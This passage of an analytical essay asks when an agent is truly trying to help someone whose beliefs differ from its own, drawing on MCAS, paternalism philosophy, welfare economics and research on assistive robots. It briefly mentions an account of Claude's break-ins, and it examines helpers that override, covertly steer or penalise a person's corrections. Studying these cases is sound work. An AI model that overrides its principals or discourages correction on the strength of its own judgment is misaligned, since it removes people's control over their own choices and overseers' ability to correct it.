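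A better reply is that MCAS was not trying to help anybody. It did have a false belief, in the minimal sense that applies to a route-planning program, because it chose its commands using a wrong value for the angle. But an agent trying to help must also represent a goal of the recipient's, and MCAS had no variable for what the pilots were trying to do. A human co-pilot who kept pushing the nose down while the captain kept pulling it up would start to wonder what the captain knew. The pilots' commands interrupted MCAS for a few seconds, but the software could not treat them as evidence about the pilots' aims or the sensor.

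If anyone was trying to help, it was the engineers, and MCAS was their means of doing so, much as a thermostat is a means of keeping people warm. So MCAS is good evidence that software can do exactly what its designers programmed it to do and still kill people, but it is not an example of a helper with a false belief. Calling MCAS "aligned" would commit us to saying the same of any car that responds correctly to the steering wheel and hits a pedestrian.

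Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and to keep MCAS from acting when their readings differ too much. This changed how the system checks its information but not what MCAS is for. If the original engineers had thought of this check and left it out, their good intentions would look less convincing.

### When does a mistake stop being an excuse?

Christiano's definition already includes some duty to check what the operator wants. For example, an aligned AI should decide whether to ask if the operator prefers apples or oranges by considering how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

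The same reasoning applies to the man at the roadside. Let *p* be his probability that the bridge is standing, and suppose it is below 0.6, so that he favours the ferry. If he diverts the traveller without checking, she gets 6. If he checks first, he can send her over the bridge when it is standing and to the ferry when it is not, which gives her an expected 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*. By his estimate, checking is therefore worth 4*p* to her. He puts *p* at 0.1, which makes checking worth only 0.4, so he can sincerely want her to get home and still not think it worth walking down to the river to look.

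But he could ask her why she is so sure. By the earlier calculation, if he bothers to stop her, he gives her utility a weight of more than 0.4, so settling the matter is worth more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to him. He has reason to ask if a question would settle it and asking would lower his own utility by less than that. If he takes the trouble to stop her but won't ask one easy question, he may have a reason for stopping her other than getting her home.

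A failure to check can also be an honest mistake. Christiano gives the example of an AI that doesn't ask because it wrongly thinks it would be rude to interrupt. Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding when to blame people for what they do out of ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know the danger because he had neglected to read a recent medical journal that described it. Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argues that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Blame must then be traced back through earlier failures, and Rosen thinks this ends only where somebody knowingly did wrong.

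We have less need to trace a mistake back to its causes when we are judging motive. The doctor is trying to help the baby when he turns on the oxygen, even if he was negligent and deserves blame for not reading something he should have read last month. His negligence is evidence about his motive only if he would have been more careful with a patient he cared about more.

Recklessness is harder to classify. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a person is negligent if they should have been aware of a serious and unjustified risk, and reckless if they are aware of it and disregard it. Someone who drives an injured friend to hospital at twice the speed limit is reckless, but is also trying to help the friend. If the same driver speeds only to get home in time for a football match, they evidently give little weight to the friend's safety. The driver is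 equally aware of the risk in both cases, so whether they are trying to help depends on whose sake they take it for.

Wilful ignorance reveals more about a person's intentions than ordinary ignorance does, because someone who avoids finding out usually suspects the answer. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents. The company didn't tell the lawyer about the copying, so the search was unlikely to find the competitor's patent. The court held that wilful blindness requires believing that a fact is probably true and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

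Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested a milder form of this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants chose between 6 dollars and 5 dollars for themselves. When they knew that taking 6 would leave another person with 1 dollar instead of 5, about three-quarters took the 5. In another version, participants did not know whether taking 6 would hurt or benefit the other person, but they could find out at no charge by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click, and when taking 6 did hurt the other person, fewer than 40 per cent took the 5. The groups were small, and some people may not have been curious, but anyone trying to help the other person would have had an obvious reason to click.

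None of this detects a helper who has talked himself into complete confidence. If the man has persuaded himself that *p* is 0, finding out is worth 4 × 0 = 0 by his own estimate, so he has no reason to check. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, but talks himself out of his doubts until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford would judge him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

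The shipowner is not a hinderer, since he doesn't want anybody to drown. But he isn't trying to get the emigrants across safely either, although he believes that the voyage will do that. A helper acts because it believes the act will serve the recipient. The shipowner already wanted the ship to sail, and he acquired the belief so that he could send it. (Anthropic's later account of Claude's break-ins has something of the same pattern.)

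Investigators found signs of this at Boeing. According to a 2020 report by the US House transport committee, the company had strong financial reasons to avoid extra pilot training for the MAX. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The engineers may still have believed that the aircraft was safe. But a company that based the decision on passengers' safety would have given that test more weight.

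This is also what the program with the perfect variable lacked. To be trying to help someone, an agent needs more than the goal of giving her whatever she wants. Its beliefs about what would serve her must also respond, at least roughly, to evidence about her and her situation, and it must be willing to make some effort to get them right, in proportion to what is at stake for her. It can still be wrong, overconfident or bad at judging evidence. But if its beliefs would stay the same whatever she said or did, or would change only when that suited some other aim of its own, then it is pursuing something else and calling it her good.

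People who need protection from a harmful person may not have to work out whether that person was trying to help. *enemies vs malefactors* argues that harmful people often lack explicit malice, and that communities should defend themselves anyway, paying more attention to patterns of harm than to intent. This is sensible advice about whom to avoid, but it doesn't settle what the person was trying to do. A pattern can also be evidence of intent, if someone's seemingly honest mistakes keep turning out in their own favour.

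So it matters where the man at the roadside got his 0.1 and what could change it. Suppose he saw the river rising last night and heard from a neighbour that the bridge had gone. The traveller tells him that she crossed it an hour ago, and he apologises and lets her pass. He was trying to help her all along, and that would be true even if she had said nothing and he had sent her to the ferry. Now suppose instead that the ferry company pays him for each passenger, and he has avoided looking at the bridge since he took the job. When she tells him that she crossed it, he replies that people often mistake one bridge for another. He may sincerely believe that the bridge is down, but he isn't diverting her for her sake.

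## By whose beliefs should the benefit be measured?

The man's diversion makes the traveller worse off by her beliefs and better off by his. So to measure the benefit of an act before anyone knows its outcome, we have to choose whose probabilities to use. We could use the recipient's, the helper's, or the ones the recipient would have if she were better informed. We could also wait and measure the benefit by the actual outcome.

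### Four standards

Let u(act, s) be the recipient's utility if the helper acts and the world is in state s, and let u(no act, s) be her utility if he leaves her alone. By a set of probabilities P, the expected benefit of the act is

B(P) = Σ P(s) × [u(act, s) − u(no act, s)]

where Σ means adding up over every possible state. In the roadside example, if *p* is the probability that the bridge is standing, the benefit of the diversion comes to 6 − 10*p*.

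| Standard | Formula | Benefit of the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's beliefs | B(P_recipient) | 6 − 10 × 0.9 = −3 |
| Helper's beliefs | B(P_helper) | 6 − 10 × 0.1 = +5 |
| Informed recipient's beliefs | B(P_informed) | 6 − 10*q* |
| How things turn out | u(act, s*) − u(no act, s*) | −4 if the bridge is standing, +6 if it is down |

Here *q* is the probability an informed recipient would give to the bridge's standing, and s* is the actual state of the world.

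All four standards use the traveller's own utilities, so they differ only about the facts. A different man might share her 0.9 and still send her to the ferry, because he thinks hurrying is bad for the character and that she ought to prefer a slow journey. He disagrees with her about ends, so a report on the state of the bridge would not settle their disagreement.

Measuring the benefit by the recipient's beliefs stops a helper from substituting his judgement for hers. It also makes sense when she knows more than he does, as people usually do about their own plans and pains. But sometimes she knows less. Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. A host who knows this and mixes him the drink anyway has raised the man's expected utility by the man's own beliefs, so by this standard a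 poisoner can benefit an unsuspecting victim.

A helper can act only on his own beliefs, and they explain what he does, but they are a poor guide to whether he did any good. Measured by his doctors' beliefs, George Washington's last treatment would count as a benefit to him. When he fell ill with a throat infection in December 1799, they drained several pints of his blood, believing it would help, and he died that night.

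Benefit can be measured by the actual outcome, which the recipient has to live with and which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a helper judged this way can get credit for luck. If a man takes his friend's rent money without asking, bets it all on one number at roulette and wins, his friend ends up richer, though few people would advise him to do it again. This standard also can't guide a helper, who has to act before anyone knows the outcome.

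### What would she think if she knew?

We can measure the benefit by the beliefs the recipient would have if she were informed, to try to correct her mistakes without replacing her goals. The idea comes from a family of theories about what is good for a person. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything they could do.

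Peter Railton gives a more careful version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk would upset his stomach further, or that clear fluids would make him feel better. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and circumstances, and who would therefore want the first to want clear fluids.

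We ask what a fully informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the answers can differ. A woman halfway through a detective novel would not enjoy the rest if she knew who did it. If we asked what she would want for herself once fully informed, we might conclude that finishing the book would not benefit her. But her informed self can still want her uninformed self to go on reading.

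It is less clear how much the informed recipient should know. If she knows everything about the bridge, *q* is 1 or 0, and this standard gives the same answer as waiting to see what happens. A more modest proposal is to give her all the evidence that she and the man have between them. Suppose they both first thought the bridge was equally likely to be up or down, and each then found independent evidence. Hers favours the bridge by nine to one, and his counts against it by the same ratio. The two cancel out, so *q* is 0.5, and the diversion is worth 1 to her.

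Now suppose they both started at 0.8, because most bridges stay up. Her evidence only had to raise the odds from four to one to nine to one. His had to bring them down from four to one in favour to nine to one against, so it must have been much stronger. Combining the evidence gives a *q* of 0.2, and the diversion is worth 4. Their beliefs are still 0.9 and 0.1, but the right way to combine them depends on how they got there, so averaging them may give the wrong answer.

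Pooling evidence can even overturn something both people agree on. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes an urn with a few white balls and many black ones. Say one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then judge whether the number of white balls drawn was even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will think the other probably drew a black one, and will give "even" a chance of only 0.1. But if both say "odd" is more likely, a listener who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

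A helper can only guess what the recipient would think if she were informed, and a meddler can always guess that she would agree with him. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose. The man at the roadside can test his guess by telling the traveller what he knows and seeing whether she changes her mind.

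### The arguments about paternalism

Paternalism is acting for someone's benefit against that person's own choice or judgement. The man who diverts the traveller is being paternalistic, even if he is right about the bridge.

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant holds that we can't benefit other people by forcing gifts on them according to our own idea of happiness, only by following theirs. He makes exceptions for young children and the insane. Other people decide what belongs to their happiness, but we may refuse to give them things that we don't think will make them happy, unless they have a right to those things.

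Kant's rule is mainly about ends. Under it, the man at the roadside should use the traveller's 10, 6 and 0, which he already does. It rules out the man who thinks she should learn to travel slowly. It gives less guidance on whose probabilities the helper should use, although its objection to force applies to both men.

John Stuart Mill considers nearly the same case as the roadside example in *On Liberty* (1859). Someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he does not desire to fall into the river. But if the danger is not certain, Mill thinks people should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or not in full possession of his faculties. Since the man at the roadside thinks there is a one in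 ten chance that the bridge is standing, Mill would let him warn the traveller but not force her to turn round.

Mill argues against interference partly because people usually know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care more about the result, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. This argument loses its force when the helper does know better. Another argument is that people may want to run their own lives, even if they run them worse. If choosing her own route is worth *k* to the traveller, the benefit of forcing her onto the ferry falls to 6 − 10*p* − *k*. The man estimates this benefit at 5 − *k*, so if she values the choice at more than 5, he should leave her alone despite his doubts about the bridge. Some opponents of paternalism would object to putting any number on *k*, because they see her choice as a right that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

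Defenders of paternalism often start from the kind of case Mill allowed. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguishes soft paternalism, which interferes only when a dangerous choice is not voluntary enough, from hard paternalism, which also overrides fully voluntary choices. Ignorance can make a choice less voluntary, because someone who drinks petrol believing it is gin has not chosen to drink petrol. Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that people choose bad means to their own ends so predictably that the state should sometimes ban those means, including cigarettes.

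Conly still claims to serve people's own ends. But most smokers know that smoking is dangerous, so her case rests mainly on the claim that they fail to act on what they know and care about, rather than on missing facts. Someone who enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk may reply that Conly has mistaken a difference in ends for an error.

### What people do when they think they know better

Even young children override requests when they have better information. In *When kids know better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an adult ask three-year-olds for objects that would not do the job she wanted to do. Nicholson's *Three-Year-Olds Know Better* reports that 58 children examined working and useless objects, such as a marker that wrote and one that had dried up. They were less likely to hand over the object the adult asked for if it didn't work.

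The children might have just preferred objects that worked, so in a second study the adult wanted the objects to throw in the bin. The children handed over whatever she asked for, working or not. In a third study, they refused to give her a useless object when she needed a working one, but not when either would do. They also warned her when she was about to use something unsuitable. These children took the goal from the adult and the facts from their own inspection of the objects, so of the four standards, they used the one that combines the recipient's utilities with the helper's beliefs.

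Older children also consider how far to depart from what someone asked for. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson tested 100 five-year-olds with a recipient who asked for chocolate. When chocolate would make the recipient sick, the children overrode the request to give fruit snacks but not to give carrots. One explanation is that fruit snacks, unlike carrots, satisfy much of a desire for something sweet.

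Overriding a request can even distinguish a helper from a hinderer. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, Yang and Liberman (2025) told 502 children aged 3 to 12 a story in which Alex asks Taylor for a particular cup. Taylor knows the cup has a hole in it, but Alex doesn't. When Alex wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children expected Taylor to hand over the other cup. When Alex only wanted to stop a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 expected this.

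In a second study, Alex always wanted water, and the children heard how the two characters felt about each other. When the characters were classmates, 77 of 129 children expected Taylor to give Alex the good cup. When they were enemies, 75 of 120 expected Taylor to give the broken one Alex had asked for. The children seem to have understood that an enemy can do harm by doing what someone asks. But they were no more likely to expect help from a friend than from a classmate. Of 110 children, 64 expected a friend to give the good cup, which is too close to half to rule out guessing.

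Adults also restrict each other's choices when both know the same facts. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 people to decide which options another participant could choose from, with at least one left available. Each option divided a payment between that day and six months later, and the options that paid more that day paid less in total. In one set, the options were nothing today and 15 euros later, 3 today and 10 later, or 5 today and 1 later.

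The design ruled out several other reasons for removing an option. The people setting the choices gained nothing from removing one. They could write advice or mark an option as a bad idea, so they didn't need to remove it to express their opinion. Removing an option also couldn't spare the choosers temptation, because each chooser ranked all three options before learning which were available.

They still removed the least patient option 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the middle option and 5.1 per cent for the most patient. About 38 per cent never removed anything. Most of those who did believed they were helping the choosers, and those who imposed stricter limits believed that limits did more good.

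Since everyone could see the payments, the disagreement was largely about how much weight to give money today, which looks like a disagreement about ends. But Ambuehl and colleagues also found that people wrongly assumed others would choose much as they did. More patient people imposed more patience on others, perhaps partly because they overestimated how patient the others were. So a person who seems to be overriding someone's ends may be wrong about what they are. The people imposing choices did give some weight to the choosers' wishes. They imposed much more patience on choosers who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient.

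### When two recipients disagree

When a helper has several recipients, they may disagree with each other. Economists have studied this problem closely because governments make decisions for many people at once. Economists often rely on the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. This principle seems hard to object to unless people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons.

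Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what is inside a pillow. Joe thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the filling is natural, and Bob puts the chance at 0.1. The loser will pay the winner 100 dollars. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner will pay 50 dollars to replace it. Each of them therefore expects to gain

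0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars.

Both want the bet, so by the Pareto principle it is an improvement. But whoever wins, together they end up 50 dollars poorer. They accept the bet only because they disagree. If they held the same belief about the pillow, whatever it was, at least one of them would refuse.

Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half of them hope it will bring in many foreign goods and end their old way of life. The others want to keep that way of life, and support the bridge because they expect it to bring little more than convenience. Mongin argues that an observer who wants to act on the people's behalf must base the decision on the people's own reasons. When those reasons conflict, unanimous support for the bridge is not by itself a reason to build it.

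Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that people who trade because they have different tastes can both gain, since tastes can't be wrong, but if they trade because they hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. So these economists count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it by their own beliefs and there is also some single belief by which everyone would gain. The pillow bet fails this test because there is no single belief by which both bettors would gain.

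Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, propose a different restriction, which they illustrate with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which means death, at −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. At 85 per cent, fighting is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, slightly more than not fighting. But they can't both be right to be so confident.

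They require society to follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to it. More exactly, if everyone is indifferent between two options and agrees on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, society must be indifferent too. They prove this condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of their utilities. With equal weights on the two gentlemen's utilities, a duel is worth 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so society prefers that the gentlemen stay at home.

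Earlier theorems had shown that if society must follow every unanimous preference and also have consistent beliefs and utilities, one person's beliefs or utilities will generally have to prevail over everyone else's. The restricted condition avoids this, but *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people can agree on a probability and still be wrong in a way that pooling their private information would reveal. The condition would then require society to follow a preference that they would all give up if they talked to each other. Mongin had considered a similar restriction and found it unconvincing because of cases like the urn.

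Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong measure welfare under a range of beliefs instead of choosing one. They assume that a planner knows somebody's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose, so the planner considers every weighted average of the beliefs people hold. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if it gives at least as much total expected welfare under all of these beliefs, and more under at least one. The pillow bet loses 50 dollars under every one of them, so the planner can conclude that refusing it is superior without knowing what is in the pillow.

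This criterion gives no ranking when an act is beneficial under one person's beliefs and harmful under another's. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the story so that Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and getting rid of a poisonous pillow would be worth 100 dollars. Cutting it open is then a good idea by Bob's beliefs and a bad one by Joe's. The roadside example has the same problem. Brunnermeier and colleagues say their criterion is not designed for a case like this, where one person chooses for herself and an observer thinks she is mistaken.

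A planner who relies only on people's own beliefs can still correct some individual errors. Suppose 100 drivers agree that 10 of them will have an accident this year, but each puts their own chance at 1 in 100 and so doesn't wear a seat belt. Their individual estimates add up to only one accident. If belts are worth wearing at the average risk of 1 in 10, the planner can conclude from the drivers' own figure of ten accidents that the group would be better off wearing seat belts, without knowing which drivers are wrong.

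### One agent with two principals

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses an example to examine what an agent should do if two people who disagree can choose its instructions together. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

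If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. But they could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this. The instruction is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other instruction would let one of them expect more, by their own beliefs, without making the other expect less.

Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for such an agent has the same form. At each step it picks the action that maximises

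w₁ × P₁(observations) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(observations) × EU₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights of the two people. P₁(observations) is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to what the agent has seen so far, allowing for what the agent itself has done. EU₁ is the first person's expected utility from the action, by that person's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen. The second person's terms work the same way. Over time, the agent gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better.

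If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake makes Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, while dividing it scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 10. No agent that keeps the weights fixed can give both of them an expected utility of 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, they would predict the observations equally well and the weights would never change.

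If the robot gives Alice the whole cake, it is carrying out an agreement that Bob preferred when he made it. An observer who saw only this might easily conclude, wrongly, that the robot was working for Alice and didn't care about Bob. To judge the robot's motive fairly, the observer would have to know what it would have done with a green cake.

The agreement is less obviously good for Alice and Bob. Half a cake each gives a total utility of 40, and a whole cake for one of them gives only 30. By the belief-neutral criterion, with equal weights on their utilities, dividing the cake is better whatever its colour. As with the pillow bet, the agreement looks attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree. Critch and Russell's theorem shows what an agent must do to give people the best results by their own beliefs, but not that those beliefs are the right ones to use. It also assumes that both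 people know they disagree and still don't want to change their minds. Critch and Russell suggest that future work look for ways to help them share information first.

### Motive and result

To judge whether an agent is trying to help, we should use the helper's probabilities, because an agent can only aim at a benefit using its own beliefs. The man at the roadside is trying to give the traveller a gain of 5, even though she expects a loss of 3. So if we define trying to help as acting to increase the other's expected utility, we have to calculate that expectation with the helper's probabilities.

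The utilities have to be the recipient's, or at least what the helper believes them to be. A person who removes the option of taking 5 euros today because he thinks the chooser would regret it is trying to help with something the chooser wants, even if he is wrong about the regret. If he removes it because he disapproves of impatience, and would do so even if the chooser were happy with the choice, he may be trying to do the chooser good as he sees it, but he isn't trying to help with any of the chooser's goals.

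Whether the agent actually helped depends on the outcome, again measured by the recipient's utilities. If the bridge was down, the man helped the traveller, however annoyed she was. Until the outcome is known, the best available evidence can show only whether he improved her chances. A drug that cures nine patients in ten improves the chances of everyone who takes it, including the patients it doesn't help.

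The traveller's beliefs do not establish the man's motive or the result of his action, but they show that he acted against her judgement. So he owes her a justification that he would not have owed if she had shared his doubts about the bridge.

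## How should a helper act when the recipient's model of the world is wrong?

To recognise a well-meaning helper, an observer needs some idea of what such a helper would do, which is not obvious when the recipient is mistaken. Suppose the roadside man's estimate of 0.1 is right, and the traveller's estimate of 0.9 is far too high. She is walking towards the bridge, and he wants her to get home.

### Five responses

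He could *obey*, and point her to the bridge when she asks the way. He could *silently compensate*, leaving her plan alone but changing what it leads to. He might send a boatman to wait at the bridge and row her across if it is down, which would be slower than walking over and worth, say, 8. He could *inform* her of what he knows and let her decide. He could *steer* her by making the ferry the better choice even under her mistaken beliefs. She values the bridge at 9 and the ferry at 6, so a toll on the bridge road would make her choose the ferry if it cost her more than 3. Or he could *override* her by diverting her to the ferry, as in the original example.

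| Response | Worth to her by his beliefs | Worth to her by her starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 9 |
| Silently compensate | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 |
| Inform, and she believes him | 6 | 6 |
| Inform, and she doesn't | 1 | 9 |
| Steer | 6 | 6 |
| Override | 6 | 6 |

Judged by her starting beliefs, anything that keeps her off the bridge leaves her 3 worse off. An observer who shares those beliefs would think that even an honest warning had harmed her, and would see nothing wrong with the man obeying her. But a hinderer who knew what the man knows would obey her too, because the bridge is where she is most likely to come to harm.

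Silently compensating for the recipient's mistake is the only response that is better than obedience whether judged by the helper's beliefs or the recipient's. However, the helper needs a boat to do it, and the recipient will be just as confident about the next bridge because nobody has corrected her.

### When is it worth telling her?

A warning helps only if it changes what she does. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* measures a warning's value by using the helper's beliefs to compare what she would do with and without it. If the man's warning lowers her probability from 0.9 to 0.7, she still heads for the bridge, so the warning is worth nothing. If it lowers her probability to 0.5, she takes the ferry, and the warning is worth 6 − 1 = 5.

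A message can help even if it contains no new facts. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* simulates a hunter searching for a hidden monster by its smell. A guide knows where the monster is but can only point at smells the hunter has already noticed. Hunters programmed to interpret pointing as an attempt to help scored higher on average than hunters programmed to treat it as a second whiff of the same smell. The advantage was not significant when the penalty for moving was very small or very large.

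Constant correction would be tiresome, so robot designers try to limit it. The robot in *MindHelper* stays silent about a false belief until that belief interferes with the person's task. The one in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) mentions only misplaced objects that matter to the task. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) also considers how far the person follows advice, and reserves advice for critical moments.

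The best response to a recipient's false belief can depend on small details of the situation. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) describes a robot and a person making a drink together. Coffee has to go in a mug and juice in a glass, but the person thinks any container will do. The robot can wait for the person to choose a drink and then fetch the right container, without mentioning the rule. If the robot has to fetch the container first, waiting won't work, so it has more reason to explain the rule or announce that they are having coffee. An observer might therefore see the robot speak up in one case and keep quiet in another, even though its motive is the same.

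Informing the recipient also requires some shared vocabulary. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that the robot's internal symbols have English meanings, so the robot stores a missing mug under a name like "mug_green" rather than "object_blob".

### Steering with the better model

Dimitrakakis and colleagues study a helper who can't change the recipient's beliefs and can only act alongside her. They model this as a *multi-view decision process*, a Markov decision problem in which two agents share a reward function and a discount factor, γ, but each have their own transition model. The helper's model, μ₁, is correct, and the recipient's, μ₂, may not be.

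A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be the expected total reward by the helper's model when the helper follows policy π₁ and the recipient follows π₂, and let u₂(π₁, π₂) be the same thing by the recipient's model. The helper commits to a policy, and the recipient responds with whatever is best by her own model. So the helper should choose the π₁ that maximises

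u₁(π₁, BR(π₁)), where BR(π₁) is the π₂ that maximises u₂(π₁, π₂).

Suppose the man has time either to lock the gate on the bridge road or to help load the ferry. His help would make the ferry quicker, and so worth 7 to her instead of 6. If he locked the gate and she went to the bridge, she would get 0. She can't see which he is doing, but she knows that he locks the gate with probability *g*. By her beliefs, the bridge is now worth 9(1 − *g*) and the ferry 7 − *g*, so she takes the ferry if *g* is above 1/4. He would rather load the ferry, so he locks the gate just over a quarter of the time, and she gets almost 6.75.

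If he always locked the gate, her expected utility would be 6. If he wrongly assumed that she shared his doubts, he would go straight to the ferry, she would go to the bridge, and her expected utility would be 1. If she really did share them, it would be 7. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that, in general, a helper that knows the recipient's model does at least as well as one that assumes the recipient shares its own, and no better than two agents who really do share a model.

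They also put a limit on how much a helper can lose by assuming agreement:

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

Here ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is the largest total difference between the two models' probabilities for what happens next. The limit is loose. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the experiments, the limit is 760 times that difference. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the limit is informative only if the models differ by less than about 0.026.

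Their main theorem gives a minimum gain from knowing the recipient's model. It covers cases where the helper works around the recipient's plan instead of changing it. Let Δ be what the helper would gain by switching to its best reply to her plan, if she stuck to the plan. A complete switch might make her change it, so the helper mixes its old policy with the new one. The gain is then at least

Δ − γD₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2) × (D₁/D₂)

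where δ is the margin by which she prefers her plan to the alternatives. D₁ measures the change in the helper's policy by its real influence on events, and D₂ measures the same change by the influence she thinks it has. The smaller D₂ is, the larger the guaranteed gain, so a helper can do more for someone who underestimates its influence.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm that works backwards from the last step. In each state, for each action the recipient might take, it looks for the mixture of helper actions that is best under the helper's model, among those that make her prefer that action under her own model. It then keeps the best of these results. The gate calculation is a one-step example.

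They tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks in which a person could override the machine but incurred a penalty for doing so. One was driving on a motorway where the faster lanes were riskier, and the person overestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of up to 50. The other was gathering food while maintaining a shelter. Helpers given the person's model did considerably better than helpers that assumed the person shared their own model, and also better than using the person's mistaken model for every decision. The gains are shown as curves, with no overall figure. When the penalty was small, helpers that assumed a shared model did even worse than using the person's mistaken model throughout, because the person kept overriding the machine and incurring the penalty.

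These simulated people knew the machine's policy and responded perfectly given their own beliefs, which real people seldom do. The helper also had to know exactly what they believed, although an earlier version of the work, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), found that a helper could be useful without knowing the person's model accurately.

This also assumes the helper is right. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) includes a test where the machine's model is wrong and the person's is right. A machine that ignored the person's model did very badly and the person often overrode it, while one that learned from the overrides found a better policy. In simulations by Dimitrakakis and colleagues, penalizing overrides more heavily brought the results closer to the best possible because it discouraged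 mistaken overrides. If the helper is mistaken, the same penalty would discourage people from correcting it.

### Doing what the recipient meant to do

A helper that wants to compensate for someone's mistakes has to find out what they are. Reddy and colleagues do this with the method they used on Lunar Lander players, which estimates from people's moves how they think the controls work. It treats the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* as proportional to exp(Q(*s*, *a*)), where

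Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ T_user(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γV(*s*′)]

T_user is the user's internal model, which gives the probability of each next state *s*′. R is the reward for that step, and V is the value of continuing from *s*′.

On tasks with a known goal, the only unknown is T_user, and the computer searches for the version of it that makes the user's actions most probable. (More than one version may fit, so they use several tasks.) Then, on a new task with an unknown goal, the machine works out what the user expected an action to do, and carries out whichever action really does that:

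*a* = the action that minimises KL( T_user(*s*′ | *s*, *a*_user) ‖ T_real(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are the same. In the drawbridge example, if the man is right about the lever, a machine using this method would leave the lever alone and operate whatever does lower the span. The machine wouldn't need to know that she was going home.

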